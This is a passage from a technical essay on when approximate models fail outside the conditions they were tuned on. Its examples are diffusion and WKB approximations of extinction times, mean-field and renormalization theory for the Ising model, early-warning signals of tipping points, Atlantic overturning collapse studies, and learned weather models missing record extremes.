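Another common shortcut errs in the opposite direction. It simplifies the diffusion further by replacing the distribution of cases with a normal curve that has the right mean and variance. Clancy and Tjia find that this fits the bulk of the distribution well when the population is large and $L$ is well above 1. But it fits the tail badly. The exponent becomes $(L-1)^2/(2L)$, which at $L=2$ is 0.25 instead of 0.193. With 1,000 people, the estimated extinction time is too long by a factor of about $10^{27}$.

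Even the normal curve does not always err in the same direction. Kessler and Shnerb's *Extinction Rates for Fluctuation-Induced Metastabilities* studies a population whose members reproduce singly and destroy each other in pairs. For a population of about 100, the normal curve greatly overestimates the probability of near-extinction, giving roughly $e^{-33}$ when the true value is near $e^{-61}$. The curve fits the ordinary fluctuations well in both models, so one cannot tell from the fit whether it overestimates or underestimates the risk.

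In a system with several stable states, a standard diffusion approximation can match the fluctuations around each one and still be wrong about which state is most stable, as Roberts, McCourt and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved diffusive approximation of Markov jump processes close to equilibrium*.

### Can a better diffusion equation fix it?

Doering and colleagues argue that, except just above the threshold, no diffusion equation can correctly give both the quasi-steady state (the distribution of cases while the infection persists) and the extinction time. A diffusion equation gets the exponent right only if its drift $f$ and noise $g$ satisfy $2f/g^2=\ln(\lambda/\mu)$. Its quasi-steady distribution is then proportional to $e^{-N\Phi}/g^2$, where $\Phi$ is the exact cost function. The true distribution is proportional to $e^{-N\Phi}/\sqrt{\lambda\mu}$, so $g^2$ must be proportional to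 $\sqrt{\lambda\mu}$ for the two to match. These two conditions determine the equation up to a constant, and the extinction time it gives has the wrong prefactor.

The remaining error is small in this example, though. If the constant is set so that the noise is right at equilibrium, the corrected equation overstates the extinction time by about 2% at $L=2$ and 5% at $L=3$, down from factors of 56 and 7 billion.

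Hänggi, Grabert and colleagues (1984), in *Bistable systems*, had already found a useful correction. The standard noise term uses the ordinary average of the upward and downward rates. They replaced it with the logarithmic mean,

$$\frac{\lambda-\mu}{\ln\lambda-\ln\mu},$$

and left the drift unchanged apart from small terms. For the infection at $L=2$, this reduces the noise by only about 4% when few people are infected, and not at all at equilibrium. Yet it restores the exact exponent. For large systems that switch between two stable states, their equation gives the correct switching rates. For populations that die out, they claimed only the right exponent.

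Their method needs detailed balance, which means that in the steady state every transition happens as often as its reverse. Processes that move along a line one step at a time satisfy this automatically, but many systems with several variables do not. Roberts and colleagues extended the method to systems slightly out of balance, and proved that the error in the cost function disappears to first order in the departure from balance. They tested it on models of electronic circuits, including a memory cell in which noise occasionally flips the stored bit, and their equation predicted the error rate better than the standard approximation did.

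### The WKB method

The more general repair is the WKB method, which the physicists Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin developed for quantum mechanics. It starts from the jump process. Let $\pi_n$ be the quasi-steady probability of $n$ infections. When $L=2$, $\pi_n$ roughly doubles with each additional infection near zero. The diffusion approximation treats $\pi_n$ as a smooth curve and expands it to second order, which is inaccurate when $\pi_n$ changes this much at each step. The WKB method instead expands the logarithm of $\pi_n$, which does change smoothly.

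Write $s$ for the change in $\ln\pi_n$ per step, so that $\pi_{n+1}\approx e^{s}\pi_n$ and $\pi_{n-1}\approx e^{-s}\pi_n$. For the distribution to hold steady, the flow of probability into each state must equal the flow out:

$$\lambda\,(e^{-s}-1)+\mu\,(e^{s}-1)=0 .$$

The nonzero solution is $s=\ln(\lambda/\mu)$, and summing it from zero to equilibrium gives the exact exponent $S$. Expanding the exponentials to second order instead gives the diffusion result, $s=2(\lambda-\mu)/(\lambda+\mu)$. The error in the diffusion exponent comes entirely from this expansion.

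This first step leaves out the prefactor. Assaf and Meerson (2016) find it in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* by calculating the next correction and joining the result to a separate solution for very small $n$, where the method breaks down. Their formula agrees very well with simulations of a standard population model. Kessler and Shnerb found that, for their population of about 100, the WKB distribution was within a few percent of the exact one almost down to zero, while the normal curve was good only between about 70 and 100.

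An exact formula for the extinction time often exists for a single population, so the method is most useful for harder problems. *Impact of network assortativity on disease lifetime in the SIS model* (2025) applies it to infections on networks, where people have different numbers of contacts and the equations have no exact solution. With several populations, researchers usually have to find the most likely path to extinction numerically, and they often get the exponent without the prefactor. Clancy and Tjia note that the exponent alone shows how the extinction time grows with the population but does not give the time in years.

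The missing prefactor can be large. *Short-time statistics of extinction and blowup in reaction kinetics* (2026) studies populations that die out within an unusually short time $T$. The method finds the right path and exponent but misses a factor proportional to $T^{-2}$, which is very large when $T$ is short. The method also needs the exponent to be large in magnitude. *Large deviations in non-Markovian stochastic epidemics* (2025) extends the method to infections whose rates depend on how long ago a person caught them, and there it loses accuracy as the average outbreak shrinks toward zero.

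The method also requires the correct rules for individual events, although some details don't matter. Clancy and Tjia found that making the length of infections more regular, or adding a delay before people become infectious, leaves the exponent unchanged. But Kessler and Shnerb changed their population so that births came in pairs at half the rate. The equation for the average stayed the same, and with about 100 members the standard deviation rose only from 12 to 14. Yet by their formulas, a population that starts with an even number of members now dies out about 120,000 times sooner.

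## Phase transitions and the loss of separation between scales

Most effective descriptions rely on a separation of scales, but a system can lose that separation as conditions change. This happens at many phase transitions, which are abrupt changes in a system's collective behavior caused by a slight change in a condition such as temperature. For example, iron loses its magnetism when heated to about 770°C. Near that temperature, atoms fluctuate together in groups of every size, so there is no natural scale at which to separate the details a description can leave out from the behavior it must keep.

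### Mean-field theory

The standard model of such a magnet is the Ising model, a lattice of spins that each point up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). Two neighbors have energy $-J$ if they agree and $+J$ if they disagree, so they tend to line up, while heat tends to disorder them. The order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases, is the average spin $m$, or magnetization. In a large lattice, it is zero above the transition temperature and nonzero below it.

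An exact calculation has to account for how every spin affects every other. Mean-field theory avoids this by replacing each spin's neighbors with their average. A spin with $q$ neighbors then feels a constant pull proportional to $qJm$, and its own average must satisfy

$$m=\tanh\!\left(\frac{qJm}{k_B T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. For small $m$ the right-hand side is about $qJm/k_BT$, so a nonzero solution exists only below $T_c=qJ/k_B$. Kenna and Berche (2014), in *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*, show that the theory leaves out just one thing, the products of neighboring spins' deviations from the average.

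On a square lattice each spin has four neighbors, so the predicted transition temperature is $4J/k_B$. Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives $2J/(k_B\ln(1+\sqrt2))$, or about $2.27J/k_B$. The prediction is 76% too high, but the theory does well away from the transition:

| Temperature, in units of $J/k_B$ | Exact magnetization | Mean-field magnetization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9993 | 0.9993 |
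| 2 | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Mean-field theory is so accurate for cold and hot magnets that tests on those alone would not reveal its failure in between. It fails there because it represents a spin's neighbors only by their average, while neighboring spins can align even when the lattice as a whole has no preferred direction. At the true transition temperature, the magnetization is zero, yet about 85% of neighboring pairs point the same way. Mean-field theory gives 50% at zero magnetization.

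Mean-field theory predicts a transition at $2J/k_B$ in a one-dimensional chain, where each spin has two neighbors, but Ernst Ising showed in the 1920s that the chain has no magnetization at any temperature above absolute zero. Reversing every spin to the right of some point raises the energy by only $2J$, however long the chain is, because only one pair of neighbors ends up pointing in opposite directions. At a temperature of $J/k_B$, where mean-field theory predicts a magnetization of 0.96, about one pair in eight is opposed, and a long chain breaks up into stretches of up and down spins that cancel out.

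The theory becomes more accurate as the number of neighbors grows. On a cubic lattice, where each spin has six neighbors, it overestimates the transition temperature by about a third. It becomes exact if every spin interacts equally with every other.

### Correlation length and the Ginzburg criterion

The correlation length $\xi$ is roughly the distance over which spins' fluctuations are correlated. Away from the transition, the correlation between distant spins falls off approximately as $e^{-r/\xi}$, where $r$ is the distance between them.

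The correlation length $\xi$ determines how well averaging works. A square block 100 spins wide contains about 2,500 independent patches if $\xi$ is 2, so its average fluctuates very little. If $\xi$ is 100, the whole block is a single patch, and averaging over it removes almost none of the fluctuation. The relative distance from the transition is $t=(T-T_c)/T_c$. As $t$ approaches zero, $\xi$ grows without limit and eventually exceeds the width of any block.

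The Ginzburg criterion turns this into a test. Averaging is safe if the fluctuations within one correlated region are small compared with the magnetization:

$$k_BT\,\chi\ll \xi^{d}m^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\chi$ is the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetization responds to a weak external field. Mean-field theory gives $\chi\propto|t|^{-1}$, $\xi\propto|t|^{-1/2}$ and $m\propto|t|^{1/2}$. With these scalings, the left side divided by the right is proportional to $|t|^{(d-4)/2}$.

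In more than four dimensions, this ratio goes to zero at the transition, so the averaging is consistent. In three dimensions it grows as $|t|^{-1/2}$, so a magnet a hundred times closer to its transition has relative fluctuations ten times larger. Physicists can therefore use mean-field theory to find where it fails, without knowing the exact answer.

How close to the transition mean-field theory breaks down depends on the material. In conventional superconductors, each correlated region contains so many electrons that the theory works at almost any temperature an experiment can reach. The test for whether mean-field theory holds concerns only how quantities vary near the transition, so passing it doesn't guarantee the right transition temperature. Even in five dimensions, where the theory passes, the predicted temperature is somewhat too high.

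### Renormalization step by step

When no single scale separates detail from summary, physicists can remove the detail a little at a time. Leo Kadanoff proposed this in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson developed it into a method of calculation a few years later. For a lattice of spins, it works as follows:

1. Divide the lattice into blocks $b$ spins wide, and replace each block with one spin, for example the direction of the majority.
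2. Shrink all lengths by a factor of $b$, so that the new lattice has the same spacing as the old one.
3. Find the interactions between the new spins that preserve the partition function, the weighted sum over all configurations from which the magnet's thermal properties follow.
4. Repeat.

For the chain, one can do this exactly by removing every second spin. Let $K=J/k_BT$. Summing over the two directions of a removed spin gives a weight of $2\cosh 2K$ if its neighbors agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct interaction $K'$ between those neighbors has the same effect if

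$$e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K .$$

Starting from $K=1$, the interaction falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. It approaches zero from any starting value, so distant spins are independent and the chain has no magnetization. Unlike mean-field theory, this calculation keeps the correlations between neighbors, and it does not predict a false transition.

On a square lattice, the same step creates interactions that the original model lacked, for example between diagonal neighbors. Wilson's method keeps track of these too. It looks for a fixed point, a set of interactions that the procedure leaves unchanged, and describes small departures from it by variables $g_i$ that change at each step by

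$$g_i'=b^{\,y_i}g_i .$$

If $y_i$ is positive, the variable grows at larger scales and is called relevant; if $y_i$ is negative, it shrinks and is called irrelevant. At the magnet's critical point, the relevant variables are the distance from the transition temperature and the external field. Almost everything else about the material is irrelevant in this sense.

### Dangerously irrelevant variables

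A variable can shrink toward zero at large scales and still be impossible to leave out. Near the transition, a simple expression for the free energy, which a magnet in equilibrium minimizes, is

$$f=\frac{t}{2}m^2+um^4,\qquad u>0 .$$

At a minimum the slope $tm+4um^3$ is zero. Above the transition, where $t$ is positive, the only solution is $m=0$. Below it, the minima are at

$$m=\pm\sqrt{\frac{-t}{4u}} .$$

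The coupling $u$ has scaling exponent $y_u=4-d$ in $d$ dimensions. In five dimensions it therefore halves every time the length scale doubles, and after ten doublings it is about a thousandth of its original size. But if $u$ is set to zero, the free energy below the transition decreases without limit as the magnetization $m$ grows, so there is no equilibrium. When $u$ is small but positive, an equilibrium exists, and its magnetization increases as $u$ shrinks. With $t=-0.01$, reducing $u$ from 0.25 to 0.0025 raises $m$ from 0.1 to 1.

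The physicist Michael Fisher drew attention to this problem in the 1980s, and *The enigmatic exponent koppa and the story of finite-size scaling* (2024) suggests that he may have noticed it a decade earlier. Kenna and Berche show that ignoring it in five dimensions makes the magnetization appear to vanish as $|t|^{3/4}$, when it really vanishes as $|t|^{1/2}$. At a relative distance from the transition of $|t| = 10^{-4}$, this makes the magnetization too small by a factor of about ten, leaving constants aside.

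Ordinary tests could easily miss the importance of $u$. Above the transition, it has no effect on the magnetization, which is zero. The susceptibility is $1/t$ above the transition and $-1/(2t)$ below it, so it doesn't depend on the size of $u$ either.

Physicists had trouble working out which quantities an effective description could get wrong. For a long time they assumed that the correlation length was safe and could not exceed the size of the system. Kenna and Berche describe calculations and simulations in which it does. In a five-dimensional lattice of width $L$ whose opposite edges are joined, the correlation length at the transition grows as $L^{5/4}$.

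This example does not apply directly to an ordinary magnet, because $u$ is irrelevant only above four dimensions. But longer-range interactions lower that limit, which may make the effect observable in experiments.

### When the detail really doesn't matter

Dangerously irrelevant variables are exceptions, and in most cases renormalization explains why effective descriptions work so well. Near its critical point, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, a fluid follows the same power laws as a three-dimensional Ising magnet, even though its molecules are very different from spins. This happens because the two systems differ only in variables whose effects shrink at large scales. A well-chosen effective theory therefore applies to more systems near a critical point, even though simple averaging fails there.

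However, the shared laws do not determine where the transition occurs. The Ising model's magnetization vanishes according to the same power law on square and triangular lattices, but the transition temperature is $2.27J/k_B$ on the square lattice and $3.64J/k_B$ on the triangular one. The location of a transition depends on details that the general theory discards, though it may be what people most need to know if the transition is dangerous.

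### Critical slowing down

One way around this is to look for signs of an approaching threshold in the system's behavior. In the free energy above, the valley around $m=0$ has curvature $t$, so it flattens as the magnet cools toward its transition. A flatter valley pushes the system back more weakly after a disturbance. This push also weakens near a fold bifurcation, where a stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear.

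Let $x$ be a small deviation from the stable state, $k$ the recovery rate and $\sigma$ the strength of the random noise $\eta$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-kx+\sigma\,\eta(t).$$

In this equation $t$ is time. The variance of $x$, and its autocorrelation between moments a time $\tau$ apart, are

$$\mathrm{Var}(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{2k},\qquad C(\tau)=e^{-k\tau}.$$

The variance and the correlation between successive years both rise as the recovery rate $k$ falls. If $k$ drops from 1 to 0.25 per year, the variance quadruples and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78.

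Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought this idea to a wide audience in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). In their model of a harvested population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 moved the population close to collapse. The standard deviation of its fluctuations rose from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90. They emphasized that such signals appear in many systems, so people might detect a threshold without a detailed model. Other researchers have since used these signals to argue that the Atlantic overturning circulation is approaching a threshold.

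The method needs separate time scales. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) explains that the noise must be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery much faster than the change in outside conditions. As the system nears the threshold, recovery takes longer and less time remains, until it cannot keep up with the changing conditions.

### Escapes caused by noise alone

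A system can also leave a stable state because of an unusually large fluctuation, as the infection in the previous section did. If conditions stay the same, the recovery rate does too, and neither the variance nor the autocorrelation rises beforehand. The system may be in danger the whole time, but its ordinary fluctuations can't be used to predict when it will escape.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, demonstrated the difference with a simulated system that has two stable states. In one run they slowly changed the conditions until the state it occupied was about to disappear. Both signals rose before the system jumped, although the variance was easier to detect. In another run they held the conditions fixed and used stronger noise, and neither signal rose before the jump.

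Even when conditions do change, the signals can understate the increase in risk. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) shows that near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the distance from the threshold, while the barrier to escape is proportional to that distance to the power 3/2. Suppose the escape rate is proportional to $e^{-20}$. Halving the distance changes this factor to about $e^{-7}$, so escape becomes roughly 400,000 times as frequent, but the variance rises by only 41%.

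Ditlevsen and Johnsen then looked for the signals in a Greenland ice core that records the Dansgaard-Oeschger events, abrupt jumps from cold to warm conditions during the last ice age. They found no significant rise in variance or autocorrelation beforehand, and concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that they were barely predictable.

Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011) disagree. In *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, they found weak signals when they analyzed the events together, and thought a bifurcation was more likely. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) supports the view that noise was at least partly responsible.

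Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured recovery more directly, by averaging the climate's response to hundreds of volcanic eruptions recorded in the ice. Recovery did not slow before the abrupt warmings. Before the abrupt coolings, three of the eight ice-core records showed a larger and longer-lasting response. Lohmann doesn't conclude from the lack of slowing that noise alone caused the warmings, because earlier work had found them predictable well in advance. Volcanic eruptions may also have triggered some of them before the climate had fully lost its stability.

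### Hidden signals and false alarms

A warning can also be missing because people measured the wrong quantity. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a measurement that mixes a variable $X$, which is approaching a fold, with an unrelated stable variable $Y$. If $\lambda$ is negative and the fold is at $\lambda=0$, the variance of the measurement is

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{4\sqrt{|\lambda|}}+\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{2\beta},$$

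where $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the strengths of the two noises as they appear in the measurement, and $\beta$ is the recovery rate of $Y$. Suppose that monitoring starts at $\lambda=-0.5$ and an alarm goes off when the variance has risen by 50%. Without $Y$, this happens at $\lambda=-0.22$, a little over halfway to the threshold. If $\sigma_Y$ is ten times $\sigma_X$ and $\beta$ is 1, it happens at about $-0.0001$, when the system has covered 99.98% of the distance.

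Stronger noise can also cause false alarms, because it raises the variance without any loss of stability. Ditlevsen and Johnsen therefore insist that both the variance and the autocorrelation must rise. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) tests a newer method that does not use the autocorrelation. The method raised no alarm in 100 simulated runs where the variance grew steadily but no bifurcation was coming.

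Seeing both variance and autocorrelation rise doesn't prove that a system is slowing down either. Chekroun and Lucarini give an example with two variables in which the recovery rates never change, but one variable's fluctuations drive the other's more strongly. This alone raises the variance a thousandfold and the autocorrelation to 0.9997. To tell such cases from real slowing down, they propose comparing the system's actual recovery rate with the rate inferred from its variance.

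Where transitions happen often, people can check the signals against what followed or find the thresholds directly. Scheffer and colleagues give lakes as an example, because ecologists can watch many of them change state. This is harder for the global climate, because there is only one and its past transitions happened under different conditions.

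## Climate and weather models in states outside their records

Scientists use computer models to study climate states that nobody has observed. Most of these models solve the physical equations for air and water on a grid. Many important processes are smaller than a grid cell, so modelers represent them with formulas tuned to observed conditions. Some newer weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations. Both kinds reproduce ordinary conditions well, but this is weak evidence about how they behave in conditions outside the records used to tune or train them.

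### Parametrization

A parametrization is a formula that estimates the average effect of small processes, such as clouds, eddies and convection, from the quantities a model does compute. For example, let $w$ be the vertical speed of the air in a grid cell and $T$ its temperature. Bars mark averages over the cell and primes mark deviations from them. The upward transport of heat is proportional to

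$$\overline{wT}=\bar w\,\bar T+\overline{w'T'} .$$

The model can compute only the first term on the right. Suppose half the air in the cell rises at 1 meter per second and is 1°C warmer than average, while the other half sinks at the same speed and is 1°C cooler. The average speed is zero, so the first term is zero, but the cell still carries heat upward. A simple parametrization estimates the missing term from the change of average temperature with height $z$:

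$$\overline{w'T'}\approx -K\,\frac{\partial \bar T}{\partial z}.$$

Modelers choose the number $K$ so that the results match observations. The formula relies on a separation of scales between the eddies and the large-scale state.

Lucarini and colleagues note that modelers usually tune parametrizations to the mean and variability of the large-scale climate, and that the effect on extremes is much less clear. Two parametrizations can agree over the whole observed range and differ beyond it. Tipping behavior is even harder to check, because the average climate shows only that opposing processes balance, while a threshold depends on how each process responds to a change.

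### The salt feedback

The main climate example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC. Warm, salty water flows north near the surface of the Atlantic, cools, sinks and returns south at depth. This carries a lot of heat to the North Atlantic.

The circulation helps maintain itself by carrying salt north, which makes the water there denser. If it weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the circulation weakens further. *Atlantic overturning* traces the idea that this feedback could shut down the circulation to a classic paper by the oceanographer Henry Stommel.

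A simplified version of Stommel's model has one box of water in the south and one in the north. Let $q_T$ be the flow that the temperature difference alone would drive. The south is saltier by $\Delta S$, which slows the flow to

$$q=q_T-c\,\Delta S ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Rain and meltwater freshen the north at a rate $F$, and in a steady state the current brings enough salt to compensate, so $q\,\Delta S=F$. Combining the two equations gives

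$$q\,(q_T-q)=cF .$$

The left side has a maximum of $q_T^2/4$, at $q = q_T/2$. If $cF$ exceeds this maximum, no steady northward flow is possible.

Suppose two such models both have a flow of 17 million cubic meters per second. In the first, $q_T$ is 18, so $cF$ is 17 and the limit is 81. The fresh water could increase almost fivefold before the circulation collapsed. In the second, $q_T$ is 30, so $cF$ is 221 and the limit is 225, and a 2% increase would be enough. Both models would look equally good if we compared only the strength of their flow with observations. We could distinguish them by also comparing the salinity difference, which is 13 times larger in the second model.

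### Are the models too stable?

Many climate scientists have thought that real climate models resemble the more stable of these two. Paul Valdes raised the possibility in 2011 in *Built for stability?*, and later studies of the models' salinity errors supported it.

van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, gradually added fresh water to the North Atlantic in the Community Earth System Model until the circulation collapsed. This was the first such collapse in that model. It took about 0.5 million cubic meters of fresh water per second, roughly 65 times the rate at which Greenland's ice sheet is now melting. In later work van Westen and other colleagues link this high threshold to persistent errors in climate models, and think that the real circulation is probably closer to tipping.

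The 2024 study also proposed a physics-based warning signal, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic. If the circulation carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, weakening it leaves more fresh water behind, which strengthens the salt feedback. Van Westen and colleagues took reconstructions of the present ocean to suggest that the circulation is on its way to tipping. But the direction of this transport may show only that a collapse is possible. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (2014) recommends combining it with other signals to judge how close a collapse is.

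Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, reached a more reassuring result with 34 climate models. Under extreme greenhouse gas levels and large additions of fresh water, the Atlantic circulation weakened but never stopped completely. Winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and water has to sink somewhere else to replace it. The Atlantic circulation could therefore stop only if a strong enough circulation formed in the Pacific, and the Pacific circulation that formed in almost all the models was too weak.

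These results conflict less than they seem to, because "collapse" has several meanings. In an *Author Correction* (2025), Baker and colleagues specify that they consider a weakening to below 6 million cubic meters per second unlikely this century. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, describe simulations extended to 2300 in which a different part of the circulation, the deep part, disappears in every model under the highest emissions and in at least one model under every emissions scenario.

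A shallow circulation remains in these simulations, but it no longer carries heat into the far North Atlantic, so the effect on Europe's climate is the same as if the whole circulation had vanished. The total strength of the flow is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because it includes flow that doesn't warm Europe.

### Results from 2026

Scientists often express the danger as a level of global warming, with a best estimate of 4°C for the Atlantic circulation and a range from 1.4°C to 8°C. van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, found that this number can leave out something essential. They raised carbon dioxide in the same model at three different rates:

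| Rise in carbon dioxide, parts per million per year | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stable up to 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 | Collapse begins at 2.02°C |
| 5.0 | Collapse begins at 1.99°C |

The actual rate over the past decade was 2.6. With slow warming, the deep ocean has time to become lighter along with the surface, so surface water in the north can still sink. With fast warming, the surface becomes lighter first and the sinking stops. The sinking can therefore continue or stop at the same global temperature, depending on how quickly the planet reached it.

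This result depends on a correction for the model's apparent excess stability. Van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 million cubic meters of fresh water per second throughout these runs. In a moderate-emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with this addition but recovered when they added only 0.18 million. The correction is reasonable if the model is too stable, but nobody knows how large it should be.

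In another model, the Atlantic overturning circulation had no tipping point. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, simulated up to 10°C of warming with a Greenland ice sheet that responded to it. The circulation weakened enough to count as collapsed by a fixed threshold, but it weakened roughly in proportion to the warming and recovered promptly when the climate cooled.

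Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether some models are now too unstable. Some of them warm too much in response to greenhouse gases, and direct measurements of the circulation since 2004 show at most a marginally significant decline. That record is still too short to settle the question, because detecting a trend probably takes 30 to 70 years.

Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks are also concerned about parametrization. In the simulations, the circulation shuts down after deep mixing stops in the North Atlantic, and the models represent that mixing crudely. The models also replace ocean eddies with a formula that spreads heat across strong currents, although real eddies can concentrate it within them. The researchers suggest checking whether eddies near the mixing regions have a similar effect, which might help the real ocean resist a shutdown. They don't conclude that the models are too unstable,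 only that nobody has ruled it out, so the errors could make the simulated circulation either more or less stable than the real one.

### Forecasting the date of a collapse

One way to avoid these uncertainties is to extrapolate from observations. In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated from signs of critical slowing down, the weakening recovery that can precede a threshold, that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century. The record of direct measurements was too short, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland instead.

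Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict tipping times from historical data. A simple calculation shows how much a small measurement error can change such a prediction. If conditions approach a fold at a steady pace, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero at the threshold. Suppose the measured rate was 0.50 per year in 1925 and 0.40 in 2000, which puts the threshold in 2133. If the true rate in 2000 was 0.35, the date is 2072, and if it was 0.45, the date is 2320. An error of 0.05 in one measurement therefore shifts the predicted date by decades or more than a century, even if the temperatures represent the circulation perfectly and the approach is steady.

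The statistical signals were also unreliable when van Westen and colleagues tested them on their simulated collapse, where the answer was known. The results depended on which period before the collapse they analyzed.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

Nobody can test a climate model against a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in today's climate. Learned weather models, which are neural networks trained on past weather, allow a more controlled test because researchers can choose which events to include in the training data. Given the state of the global atmosphere, these models predict its state some hours later, and repeating this step gives a forecast for days ahead.

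Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on several versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. ("Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the record.) For one version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed 25% of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a comparison version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained the model five times on each version, from different random starting points.

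They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the highest, with pressures below 970 hectopascals. Models trained on the complete data, or on data with random removals, forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. In forecasts from models trained without strong storms, the storms strengthened normally for about a day, then much more slowly near the 988-hectopascal limit, and their pressure barely fell below 980. If a storm had already passed the limit when the forecast began, these models predicted that it would weaken.

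For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from the models trained on strong storms reached Category 5. Every forecast from the models trained without such storms kept the storm's pressure above 980 hectopascals. A forecaster relying on the second group would have expected a moderate storm and would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Ordinary tests did not reveal this because the models had similar accuracy for global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. The training data also included very low pressures, since storms outside the tropics often have them. But those storms get their energy differently, and they did not help the model predict strong tropical cyclones.

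Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin hurt the forecasts much less. Storms in the western Pacific accounted for about half of the removed data and those in the North Atlantic for about 9%. With either group removed, the model still predicted that Category 5 storms in that basin would intensify, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. The network evidently learned something about strong storms in one ocean from those in another, so its performance depends on whether the training data contain a similar process anywhere.

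Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical balance between pressure and wind. The forecasts did not obey it within about 200 kilometers of a storm's center, and the model trained on all the data did no better. That model's success with strong storms therefore did not come from learning this balance. Sun and colleagues used an early model, FourCastNet, and tested only tropical cyclones, but they expect newer models that learn in the same way to have the same limit.

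### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined real records, using the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 for each place on land and each month. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heat wave can be counted many times because it breaks records in neighboring grid cells.

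Zhang and colleagues compared several learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the learned models were more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They liken this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

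Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, dispute this interpretation. Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimize squared error, which on average is smallest when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C and a 70% chance of 32°C, the forecast that minimizes squared error is 34.4°C. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it can reach 40°C.

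Choosing cases by their outcome can also make even the best forecast look biased. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed and the best forecast explains 90% of their variance. On days that turn out 10°C above average, the forecast will be too low by a mean of 1°C, and on days 15°C above average, by 1.5°C. Errors that grow as temperatures get more extreme therefore don't prove that a model has a cap.

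Neither point fully explains HRES's advantage, though. In the simple example, a single realistic run would be too low by the same amount on average. Averaging should also matter most in long-range forecasts, which are more uncertain, but the gap was largest at short range. And HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues chose cases based on the forecasts instead of the outcomes.

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also tested the physics-based forecasts with a statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which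 is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it did not.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | Reduction in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

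The learned ensembles missed far fewer records than the physics-based ensemble and gave more trustworthy probabilities. This result depends partly on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. The two standard reconstructions contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, but share only 317,268. When scored against one of them, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some forecast lengths. The learned ensembles did better again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Even so, 50–52% of the station records were hotter than all of the learned ensembles' forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

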